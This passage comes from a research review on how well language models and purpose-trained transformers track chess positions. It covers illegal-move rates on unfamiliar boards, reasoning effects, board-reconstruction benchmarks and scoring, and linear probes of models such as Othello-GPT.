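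Between March 2023 and August 2025, the GPT models' rate of illegal moves in familiar openings fell from 62.8 to 3.0 per cent. On randomly placed boards it fell from 95.8 to 65.0 per cent, and almost all of that improvement came with GPT-4o. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing where models have few familiar patterns to draw on. But this series has only three models, and GPT-5 was designed to reason before it answers, so the minimal setting leaves out much of what was new about it. All the models in the table now have newer successors.

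### Positions with the king in check

A player in check has to move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. The side to move was in check in 54.0 per cent of the positions with randomly placed pieces but in 0.4 per cent of the familiar openings. Depending on the model, 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves in the random positions were made when the side to move was in check.

GPT-3.5 was at the low end of that range. On randomly placed boards, it made illegal moves in 99.3 per cent of positions with check and 87.8 per cent of positions without. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, at the high end, made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of positions with check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9 per cent of the others (two of 230). Its decline on randomly placed boards therefore comes almost entirely from positions with check, and two errors are too few to show that unfamiliar boards cause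 it any other difficulty.

More of the effect remains for the models that answered without much reasoning. In positions without check, GPT-4o moved illegally in 32.7 per cent of the randomly played positions and 51.7 per cent of the randomly placed ones, and every other model also did worse on the randomly placed boards. Some of this gap may still come from the rule against exposing one's own king. A piece is pinned if it shields its king from attack, and moving it out of the way is illegal even when the king is not in check. Scattered pieces leave many open lines to the king, so randomly placed boards probably contain more pins than ordinary ones. Pleiss and colleagues do not report how many illegal moves involved pins.

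The comparison between familiar openings and randomly played positions depends much less on check, because only 17 of the 500 randomly played positions involved check. Even if Gemini 3 Flash made an illegal move in all 17, the other 24 of its 41 illegal moves came in the 483 positions without check, a rate of about 5 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in the openings. The same calculation gives Claude Opus a rate of at least 14 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent in the openings.

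It is less clear whether unfamiliar boards make checks themselves harder to handle, because only two of the familiar openings had a check, too few for a matched comparison. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved illegally in 11 of the 17 randomly played positions with a check, so it has trouble with checks even on fairly ordinary boards.

### Other differences between the positions

The familiar openings are also much closer to the start of the game than the randomly played positions. The program that collected them searched outward from the starting position and stopped when it had 500 common enough positions. Pleiss and colleagues print the Ruy Lopez after White's third move as their example. Most pieces in such positions are still on their original squares, while ten random moves by each side leave more pieces out of place and more lines open.

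A model might therefore make more illegal moves in the randomly played positions partly because more has changed since the start, not only because the positions are rare. Common positions from the tenth move of well-known openings would be a better match, and they are available, since some main lines are more than thirty moves long.

The rate of illegal moves also depended on notation, but every model made illegal moves most often on boards with randomly placed pieces, in both standard notation and UCI. Each reply gave the move in both notations, so a model could write a legal move in one and an illegal move in the other. Averaged over the three kinds of position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves 33.8 per cent of the time in standard notation and 29.7 per cent in UCI. GPT-4o also did better in UCI, by about five percentage points, while GPT-3.5 did worse by nearly six.

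For every model except Claude Opus, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were unreadable as chess moves. For Claude the figure was 14.4 per cent, mainly because many of its answers reached the length limit. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves on randomly placed boards falls from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent, close to Gemini's. The lower figure may understate Claude's rate of illegal moves, because Claude probably began to reason in writing on the boards it found hardest, and leaving out those answers removes those boards.

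Pleiss and colleagues expect that people would play more slowly on these boards but would not break the rules more often. Nobody has tested this yet. A fair test would have to give people the FEN line instead of a picture of the board and, for comparison with the models that barely reasoned, make them answer quickly. Under those conditions, even a strong club player would probably miss some checks. The results show that the models apply the rules less reliably on unfamiliar boards, but not that people would do better with the same input.

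### The effect of written reasoning

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves fell from 21.0 per cent to zero in randomly played positions and from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent on randomly placed boards. It also used many more tokens when the position was unfamiliar, averaging about 3,400 for an opening, 11,800 for a randomly played position and 17,000 for a randomly placed one.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 played legal moves more often, and its legal moves were also better. Pleiss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. On boards with randomly placed pieces, the average loss from GPT-5's legal moves was 537 with minimal reasoning and 186 with moderate reasoning. Without much reasoning, none of the GPT models chose better moves on these boards than a program picking legal moves at random.

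Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They calculated how much 1,000 tokens of output improved GPT-5's moves, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. The moves improved by 22.5 per cent in familiar openings, 7.2 per cent in positions reached by random play and 3.8 per cent in positions with randomly placed pieces.

These figures are the total improvement divided by the number of tokens in thousands:

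- familiar openings: 77.2 ÷ 3.43 = 22.5
- randomly played positions: 85.3 ÷ 11.80 = 7.2
- randomly placed positions: 64.7 ÷ 16.95 = 3.8

Reasoning therefore reduced the loss by a larger percentage in randomly played positions than in familiar openings, but the reduction per token was only a third as large because GPT-5 wrote more. A reduction can't exceed 100 per cent, so the reduction per token will usually fall when a model writes more about a harder position, whether or not it is relying on memory. The illegal-move results are also hard to reconcile with the memorisation argument, because GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal move in all 500 randomly played positions, none of which occurs in the database of master games.

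### Models trained only on chess

The large models made errors when they answered without written reasoning, which could mean that a transformer can't apply the rules on a strange board in a single pass. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, provide evidence against this. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 525 million positions from online games. It learned to predict Stockfish's top move from each position's FEN line. It chose its move in a single pass, and nothing in the program prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

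The researchers removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones:

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions and puzzles | 100 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6 |
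| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 |
| Starting positions of Chess960 | 96.5 |
| Starting positions with any order of pieces | 97.0 |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2 |

In Chess960, a variant of chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order that follows a few restrictions. Mészáros and colleagues list the model's moves from these starting positions, and 925 of the 959 were legal. This is weak evidence that the model tracks the board, because 851 of the moves were usual first moves with a pawn. The pawns start in their normal places, so these moves are legal however the pieces behind them are arranged. The 34 illegal moves must therefore all be among the other 108, which means the model was wrong almost a third of the time when a move's legality depended on where the pieces stood.

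The puzzles are a better test. The model made only four illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece. There was a pinned piece on the board in 342 of the puzzles, so the model nearly always followed the rule even with pins. However, the puzzles resemble ordinary positions in most other ways.

The boards full of knights and rooks are much further from anything in the training data. They also rule out check as an explanation, because Black has only a king and so can't check White or pin a white piece. The model still moved illegally on about one board in ten. At least for this model, then, unfamiliar boards cause some errors unrelated to king safety.

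The model's progress during training also fits the earlier prediction for a rule-based system. It learned to make legal moves in familiar puzzles first and in unfamiliar ones soon afterwards, and by the end its accuracy was almost perfect on both. A system that relied on familiar patterns should have kept a larger gap between the two.

A fairly small transformer can therefore apply most of the rules in a single pass, on many boards unlike those it was trained on. Its training probably explains much of the difference from GPT-5 and Gemini. It learned from hundreds of millions of FEN lines, each paired with a legal move, and its input always had the same length and layout. But nobody seems to have tested it on the boards that Pleiss and colleagues used, which have randomly placed pieces and many checks.

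Tang draws a more sceptical conclusion from KinGPT, the puzzle-trained model described earlier, which has 25 million parameters. KinGPT found the best move in 81.7 per cent of positions from new checkmate puzzles, while ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on many kinds of chess text, found it in 27.9 per cent. Because KinGPT can only choose chess moves, Tang argues that high puzzle scores mostly reflect pattern matching rather than an understanding of the game.

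The comparison shows that a puzzle score alone is poor evidence of general chess ability, but it doesn't show how KinGPT chooses its moves. The test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, although no exact position appeared in both, so the test did not include the kind of unfamiliar position where copying patterns and applying rules would give different results. Mészáros and colleagues also trained their model only on positions and moves, and it learned rules that carried over to new kinds of position.

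Tang also paired a general language model, RedPajama 3B, with a program that checked its moves. The model found a legal move in 50.8 per cent of positions when it had ten independent tries, and in 95.3 per cent when the program responded to each illegal move. But each response included a list of all the legal moves, so the model could succeed by copying one.

### Misreading the board

Hu and colleagues found signs that models misread FEN lines in the rotation test described earlier. The six models returned no evaluation for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of those 1,367 cases the model called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 its stated reason was that one side had more than one king. Every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour.

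The prompt told the models to check for extra kings, which may have encouraged this mistake, but they received the same prompt before the rotation, so the placement of the pieces is a more likely cause. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king was on one of the two ranks where Black's pieces normally start, and a FEN line lists those ranks first. If the models tend to treat pieces at the start of the line as Black's, they may misread a white king there. In that case, some of the illegal moves on randomly placed boards probably came from misreading the position rather than from failing to apply the rules.

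A tester could check this by describing the same boards in another way. Hu and colleagues compared FEN lines with prose descriptions that listed the square of every piece. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for 97.4 per cent of the positions, while Grok 4.1 Fast's were that close for 54.2 per cent. But the positions came from the first 20 half-moves of real games, so the results don't show whether a list of pieces would help in an unfamiliar position.

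The models evaluated reflected positions more consistently than rotated ones. When left and right were swapped, the share of pairs with similar evaluations ranged from 27.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76.0 per cent for DeepSeek Chat. This test differs from the human experiment with mirrored positions because the original positions came from random play. They were already unfamiliar, so reflecting them made them little more so.

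Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. The models rejected between 44.2 and 96.0 per cent of them. A high rejection rate is good evidence only if a model also accepts legal positions, which some models did far more often than others. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0 per cent of the impossible positions and gave no evaluation for 14.0 per cent of the legal ones in the rotation test. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 55.6 per cent of the impossible positions and gave no evaluation for 52.8 per cent of the legal ones, so it hardly distinguished impossible positions from legal ones.

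### Finding the best move

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a harder test that also begins with random play. Each side makes six random moves, and then Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength. The benchmark takes 100 positions from these games, each with a single best move that the weakened engine missed. The models receive a FEN line and can write up to a million tokens before they answer.

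Five chess players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The top two, rated 2400 and 2035, found the best move in 75 per cent of them, while a player rated 2265 found it in 50 per cent. The other two, rated 1700 and 2000, scored 47 and 40 per cent. Each player tried too few puzzles for the ranking to mean much, but the scores show that people who know the rules can still miss the best move in an unfamiliar position.

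When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the puzzles. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is not a guide to what they can do now. In October 2026 Epoch AI ran every available model again on the revised benchmark. Both versions count only exact matches with the best move, so an illegal move and a legal but weaker one both score zero.

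## Rebuilding the board from a list of moves

To find out what position a model has reconstructed from the moves alone, a tester can ask about one piece at a time or ask for the whole board.

### Asking where one piece is

Toshniwal and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, using only game records in UCI notation. Such a model can't answer a question in words, but it can complete a partial move. Given the starting square, as in the f1 example earlier, it has to predict the landing square. That prediction depends on the rules of movement as well as on tracking, so the researchers also wanted a test of location alone.

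They got one by changing the training text slightly. Before a random 15 per cent of the moves, they inserted the letter of the piece that was about to move, so that "g1 f3" sometimes became "N g1 f3". From this the model could learn that a piece letter comes before the square where such a piece stands. In the test, the game itself contained no letters, and the tester added one at the end:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 N

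It is White's turn and White's knights are on f3 and b1, so either square is a correct next token. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model had not tracked the knight's move to f3, and an answer of c6 would suggest that it had confused Black's knight with White's.

The researchers asked 1,000 such questions about positions 51 to 100 single moves into games that were not in the training data. After training on 200,000 games, the model gave a correct square every time when asked about the kind of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6 per cent of the time when asked about another kind that could have moved. After training on 15,000 games, it scored 91.3 and 89.3 per cent.

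Landing squares were harder for the models to predict. The next table sorts the illegal answers to 1,000 questions that gave the starting square of the move actually played. These models were trained on text without piece letters.

| What was wrong with the landing square | After 15,000 games | After 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| The piece on the starting square doesn't move that way | 168 | 1 |
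| Another piece is in the way | 48 | 10 |
| The move leaves the player's own king in check | 40 | 12 |

The first kind of error is the clearest failure of tracking, because the model is wrong about which piece is on the starting square. More training almost eliminated these errors, but the others fell more slowly. Each of the others involves several pieces and could come from tracking the board wrongly or from applying a rule badly.

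The model trained on 200,000 games gave an illegal square about 2 per cent of the time when the tester named the piece actually moved in the game, and about 8 per cent of the time when the tester named a different piece that could legally move. It did worst when the king was in check and the tester named a different piece, getting 16 of 33 positions wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may have been imitating how people get out of check, without learning a general procedure.

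They also limited how far back a model could look. With 50,000 training games, a model that could see only the last 50 tokens, or 25 single moves, gave a legal landing square 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for one that could see the whole game. That makes sense, since a rook may stand on the same square for forty moves, and the recent moves may not show where it is.

These experiments are good evidence that a transformer can learn to follow pieces from move lists alone. They don't show that it tracks the whole board correctly at any one moment, because each question concerns one piece or one kind of piece. The experiments also leave out pawns and castling rights, and all the test games came from human play.

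### Scoring a whole board

When a model writes out a complete position, the tester can count the correct squares or accept the answer only if everything is correct. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

Scoring by the share of squares correct can give a high mark to a model that ignores the moves. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, eight squares differ from the starting position, so a model that writes out the starting position gets 56 of 64 squares right, or 87.5 per cent. In an endgame with ten pieces left, an empty board would score 84 per cent.

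Exact scoring is much stricter. Suppose a model gets each square right with a probability of 0.992, and errors on different squares are independent. The chance that the whole board is right is then

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

This model makes about one wrong square for every two boards, yet it fails on 40 per cent of them.

In practice, errors on different squares are correlated. A model that leaves a knight on g1 after it has moved to f3 gets both squares wrong. If every error came as such a pair, there would be 32 chances to go wrong instead of 64, and the model would get 0.992³², or 77 per cent, of boards completely right. Data from Walker and Lyons show the same effect. On full-length random games, their largest transformer got 99.33 per cent of the individual facts about the state right. With 75 facts per state, independent errors would give an exact-state accuracy of 60 per cent, but it was 73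 per cent.

Some early tests used neither method and measured how similar the model's FEN line was to the true one. *ChessGPT* (2023), which introduced the chess model of that name, reported similarity scores below 10 per cent for its two comparison models. Even the starting position's FEN line shares much of its text with those of most positions a few moves later, so these models were probably not producing recognisable boards.

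### Comparing the moves each board allows

Harang and colleagues object that counting squares treats all errors as equally serious. If a predicted board is perfect except that one king is missing, more than 98 per cent of its squares are right, but no one could play chess on it. They compare boards by what can happen next. Let s be the true state, ŝ the model's prediction, and Aₘ(s) the set of all sequences of m moves that are legal from s. Their precision score is

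pₘ(s, ŝ) = probability that x ∈ Aₘ(s)

where x is a sequence of m random legal moves from the predicted board. The tester makes a random legal move on the predicted board, then another, and so on, and checks whether the same sequence is legal on the real board. The recall score, rₘ, works in the other direction, starting from the real board and checking the moves on the predicted one.

In the earlier example, the model still has White's knight on g1 after 2.Nf3 Nc6. Of the 29 legal moves on its board, 21 are legal on the real board, so precision is 21/29, or 72 per cent. The real board has 27 legal moves, including the same 21, so recall is 21/27, or 78 per cent. By comparison, the model has 62 of the 64 squares right, or 97 per cent.

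Longer sequences make the test harder. If a fraction q of the sequences survives each move, the score for m moves is qᵐ, which soon becomes tiny. Checking sequences at random would then rarely find one that survives, so Harang and colleagues estimate the surviving fraction at each step separately and multiply the results.

The only parts of the method specific to chess are the transition rule and the list of possible actions. The score drops only for errors that change which moves are legal. If the model writes `b` instead of `w` for the side to move, the score drops to zero even when all 64 squares are right, because every move on the predicted board belongs to the wrong player. A wrong move number doesn't lower the score, so the method can't replace exact scoring for checking that every part of the state is correct.

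Harang and colleagues took 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess, divided them into five groups, and cut each group at a different length between 5 and 50 moves. They then gave the moves to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for the FEN line. The average precision for four-move sequences was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. If the proportional loss was the same at each of the four moves, each move reduced precision to about 88 per cent of its previous value for the shortest games and 35 per cent for the longest.

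Even 0.6 is far better than chance, as random boards scored about 0.0008. After five moves, many games are still in a well-known opening, so the resulting position may have appeared in GPT-4o's training data. By move 50, almost every game is new. The decline could come from the number of updates, the loss of familiar positions, or both, and only a test on random games of the same lengths could separate these causes.

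Harang and colleagues also report that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one. That is hard to reconcile with a four-move score of 0.015, since each of the three later moves would have to eliminate about three quarters of the remaining sequences. They may mean moves GPT-4o would choose itself, which are often legal even when it has the board slightly wrong.

Overall, their score ranked the answers similarly to edit distance, the number of character changes needed to correct the FEN line. The two rankings agreed much less within groups of longer games. Once a model's boards are badly wrong, the number of wrong characters is little help in judging which board is closer to being playable.

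A poor score on this task is also weaker evidence about whether a model tracks the game than a good one. Harang and colleagues point out that a model may have tracked the game but failed to write the position down correctly, and that rewording the prompt or having the model reason in writing can change the answer substantially. It is much harder to explain how a model could write a correct FEN line deep into an unfamiliar game without tracking it.

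### Reasoning models

In Aidan Cooper's 2025 benchmark PGN2FEN, a language model receives the record of a game and has to give the final position, with credit only for an exact FEN line. Wen, Tang and Anderson cite it in *ChessQA* (2025) as evidence that models have trouble reconstructing positions over long games. Their benchmark includes an easier version, in which the model receives a starting position as a FEN line, followed by 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 single moves in UCI notation, and has to give the resulting FEN line.

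These three tasks belong to a group of 11 on the basic rules, with 1,100 questions in total. Wen and colleagues report that GPT-5, with medium reasoning, answered 97 per cent of them correctly. If the tasks are equal in size and all the errors were in the three tracking tasks, GPT-5 would still have given the exact position about 89 per cent of the time. So a reasoning model from 2025 could reliably follow at least a short sequence of moves. This is a much better result than Harang and colleagues got from GPT-4o, though on an easier task.

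GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark, which also covers tactics and judging positions, rose from 44.0 to 79.3 per cent when Wen and colleagues turned reasoning on. Some of its remaining mistakes involved pieces that were not on the board. The model starts from a FEN line, so it can get the final position wrong by misreading that line or by updating the board incorrectly. Scores rose when the prompt also listed where each piece stood, which suggests that misreading was common.

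Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, tested much longer games, though they asked for a move instead of the position. They gave each model 1,000 positions from games between language models, and presented the same positions in several ways. In the "blindfold" version, the model received only the moves, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns. In others it received the current board, with or without a list of legal moves. This is almost exactly the three-way comparison suggested earlier. The table gives the percentage of legal moves:

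| Model | Moves only | Board | Board and list of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7 | 85.5 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.6 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 43.6 | 90.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 68.4 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3 | 64.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 97.5 |

The first four are reasoning models, and all of them did worse without the board. Removing the board lowered o3's result by 11 percentage points, while removing the list of legal moves had lowered it by less than 2, so most of its illegal moves in the blindfold version probably came from losing track of the position. ByteDance's Doubao dropped 47 points when it had to work from the moves played.

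Liu and colleagues read the answers from Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 and found that both models tried to rebuild the board in writing and had great difficulty in long games, especially those of more than 90 turns. The reasoning models could write at most 16,384 tokens. Rebuilding a board move by move uses a lot of text, so some of these failures may have occurred because the model reached that limit.

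Each of the last three models made legal moves at least as often from the move list as from the FEN line. Liu and colleagues call GPT-4.1 and Qwen "lazy" because they mostly continued from the last move without working out the position, and say they were "more like guessing". But guesses made with no information about the board are unlikely to be legal three times out of four, dozens of moves into a game. More likely, these models retain much of the position from the move list and read FEN lines poorly, as ChatGPT-3.5 seemed to do in 2023.

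If so, subtracting one column from another measures tracking errors only when the model reads the board well, and o3 is the only model in the table that clearly did. All these models are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Ten million games

Walker and Lyons report the most thorough data on exact reconstruction. They trained networks on 10 million human games from Lichess to output the complete state after every move. Each state has 75 parts: the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, four castling rights, two labels for en passant and four for the two move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right.

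The researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, which differ in how a new move can change their internal state. Each model came in four sizes, from about 3 million to about 43 million parameters (the numbers a network learns). Even the largest is tiny compared with a commercial language model. The test sets were 10,000 human games, 10,000 games of random legal moves, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

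The table gives exact-state accuracy for the largest networks, as a percentage of all states in each test set. The last column counts a state as correct even if the move counters are wrong.

| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, ignoring counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.10 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.64 |
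| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.43 |

On human games, the networks were almost perfectly accurate and differed very little. About 22 per cent of the states in the human test games also occur in the training games, ignoring the counters, but memorisation does not explain the result, because accuracy on the other states was still between 99.93 and 99.98 per cent.

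The networks make more errors on random games of the same lengths. Both sets contain exactly 699,713 states, so the extra errors can't come from having more moves to follow. They also can't come from moves that are new to the networks, because the random games contain none.

The matching doesn't control for how often each kind of move occurs. People nearly always promote a pawn to a queen. A random player chooses equally among queen, rook, bishop and knight, so three in four of its promotions are of a kind that was rare in the networks' training games. Some of the gap may therefore reflect too little training on rarely used rules rather than the strangeness of the positions. Walker and Lyons suggest testing promotion, castling and en passant separately, but no one has yet run those tests.

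The gap between human and random play looks larger when measured over whole games than over single states. Mamba-3's exact-state accuracy fell from 99.99 per cent on human play to 99.03 per cent on random play, while the share of games in which it had every state right fell from 99.76 to 89.38 per cent. With the earlier formula for accumulating errors and an average game length of 69 single moves, that is roughly one first mistake in 29,000 moves of human play and one in 600 moves of random play.

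The difference shows that Mamba-3 benefits from familiar material, but a system that only recognised positions would make far more than one mistake in 600 moves. At most 11 per cent of the states in the shortened random games occur in the training data, yet even the weakest of the four largest networks got 96.6 per cent of the states exactly right. The networks most likely learned a very good general procedure for updating the board, with some weak spots that human games rarely expose. People who follow dictated games also do better when the play is familiar, though they lose track much sooner than the networks.

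Gated DeltaNet fell to last place on the full-length random games mostly because it got the move counters wrong. It gave both counters correctly in 65.92 per cent of states and all 64 squares correctly in 87.44 per cent. If the counters are left out of the scoring, it ranks second again.

Human games seldom last much beyond a hundred moves by each side, so the networks had little or no training on higher move numbers. Around the 500th single move, all four networks scored zero for exact states, though they still got 93 to 97 per cent of the 75 parts right. The move number does not affect which moves are legal. A tester who wants to know whether a network can follow the pieces should report the board separately, as Walker and Lyons do in an appendix, because the headline figure of 61.19 per cent greatly understates how well Gated DeltaNet does this.

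Testing only on human games would have hidden most of the differences between the smaller networks too. At the second-largest size, all four networks scored at least 99.85 per cent on human games, but between 92.51 and 98.06 per cent on random games of the same lengths. Their scores on human games differed clearly only at the two smallest sizes. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74.44 per cent of states right and Gated DeltaNet got 99.12 per cent.

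Walker and Lyons also replaced each recurrent network with a version that can change its internal state in fewer ways, which theory suggests should make tracking harder. On the shortened random games, the simpler versions of SLiCE and Mamba lost between 3 and 22 percentage points, depending on size. The simpler Gated DeltaNet did worse at the three smaller sizes but very slightly better at the largest. The researchers trained each final network only once, and their error margins account for the choice of test games but not for variation between training runs. Small differences between networks, including this reversal, could therefore change with retraining.

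These results show what a network can learn when it is trained to give the correct board after every move. A general language model is instead trained on many move lists, mostly without the matching positions, and learns to track the board only as far as this helps it predict the text. Toshniwal and colleagues came closer to this case by training their models on moves and a few piece letters, but they tested them only on human games.

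The tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 also used positions from human games, so they can't show how much either model depends on familiar play. Walker and Lyons have published their test games. A tester could give a general language model the human games and the random games of equal length, ask for the FEN line at several points in each, and score the board, castling rights and move counters separately.

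## Probes compared with behaviour

A model can track a game correctly and still write the FEN line badly, or lose track of a piece and still output a legal move. A probe avoids both problems by decoding the board from the model's internal activations. But it can also find information that has no effect on the model's output.

### Training and scoring a probe

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. Neither model ever received a board or the rules. At each layer the model represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers, x. For each square, the probe has 13 lists of 512 weights, one for each thing that could be on the square, and computes

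score(k) = w(k) · x

P(k) = e^score(k) ÷ (sum of e^score(j) over all 13 answers j)

The first line is a weighted sum, and the second turns the 13 scores into probabilities. Karvonen ran the finished model on 10,000 new games and adjusted the probe's weights until the correct answers got high probabilities, then tested the probe on another 10,000 games.

The best probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares for the larger model and 99.1 per cent for the smaller one. Karvonen had first announced 99.2 per cent, a rate at which about half of all boards could still contain a mistake.

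The same kind of probe got about 75 per cent of squares right on untrained networks with random weights, which is easy because many squares are empty and many pieces seldom move. A probe that mostly predicted "empty" would do badly on the pieces, but Karvonen's scored at least 0.97 for every type of piece on a measure that penalises both missed pieces and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The scores on the untrained networks were 0.47 to 0.68.

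Linear probes are useful because they can only compute a weighted sum, so when one reads the board accurately, the network must already have computed most of the board state. Whether a black knight stands on c6, for example, depends on whether one moved there, whether it has left and whether anything has captured it, and a weighted sum of the moves can't combine those conditions. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested linear probes at different layers of a 12-layer chess transformer. The probes classified 78 per cent of squares correctly from the input alone and 95 per cent from the sixth to eighth layers.

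### Control tasks

A more powerful probe might compute the board position itself instead of reading it from the network. The moves determine the position, so a large enough classifier could learn to reconstruct it from any record of the moves in the network's activity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They worked with language, where a common probing task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "run" might always be a 17 and "table" a 4. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They then defined

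selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a random control task always comes from the probe alone. One probe in the paper seemed unselective because it scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, but other results in the paper suggested the opposite. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself, though a low one is reassuring.

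A board probe could also rely on the length of the game, since on move two nearly every piece is still on its starting square. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut in written reasoning. It gives all hidden states at the same point in the text the same random label. A control probe can learn these labels only by recognising the point in the text, and the real probe has to outperform it. Chess researchers could build a similar control by giving all hidden states at the same move number the same random label.

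### Othello-GPT

Much of the argument about probes began with the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

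Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. A small neural network used as a probe got 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained model. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in a way that a weighted sum couldn't capture.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. Those probes were trained to classify each disc as black or white, but the model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Recovering the colour requires combining the owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared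 with 61.8 per cent for guessing the most common contents of each square at that point in the game. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since a probe trained with different labels may find it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They measured how well the models' internal features could be aligned with one another, which doesn't require a classifier trained on the true board. They report that the models learned highly similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the board representation is an accident of one network or one probe. But it doesn't show that any of the models uses a correct representation of the board, because models trained on the same task could learn the same shortcuts.

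### Editing the decoded board

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change that information and check whether the model's output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until their probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, then let the model continue from there. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

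The edit also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Like random chess positions, these boards are useful because they can't have appeared in the model's training data. They are much less strange, though, since each differs from the model's original board by a single square.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with one addition:

x′ = x + αp

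Here p is the direction the probe associates with, say, "mine" on a given square, and α sets the size of the change.

They also found that the model's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. If the model always worked out the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared before the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use more than one method at once.

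*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by a group that included Karvonen, took this further. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite it as showing that the model's representation of the board is fragmented. On this view, the model gets the board right by applying many local rules instead of one general procedure. One such rule might be "if the opponent has just played on c4, d4 is mine and e4 is theirs, then d4 is now theirs". The same pattern one row higher would need its own rule.

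Like chunks, these rules are tied to particular squares, and a large enough collection can cover nearly every ordinary position. But a chunk is a remembered arrangement, while a local rule computes a change and works on any board that meets its condition, however odd the rest of the board is. A system made of such rules could do well on most random games and still fail on a rare combination that no rule covers. Such a system tracks state, but with gaps, and a probe's average accuracy can be high despite them.

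### Removing a piece in chess

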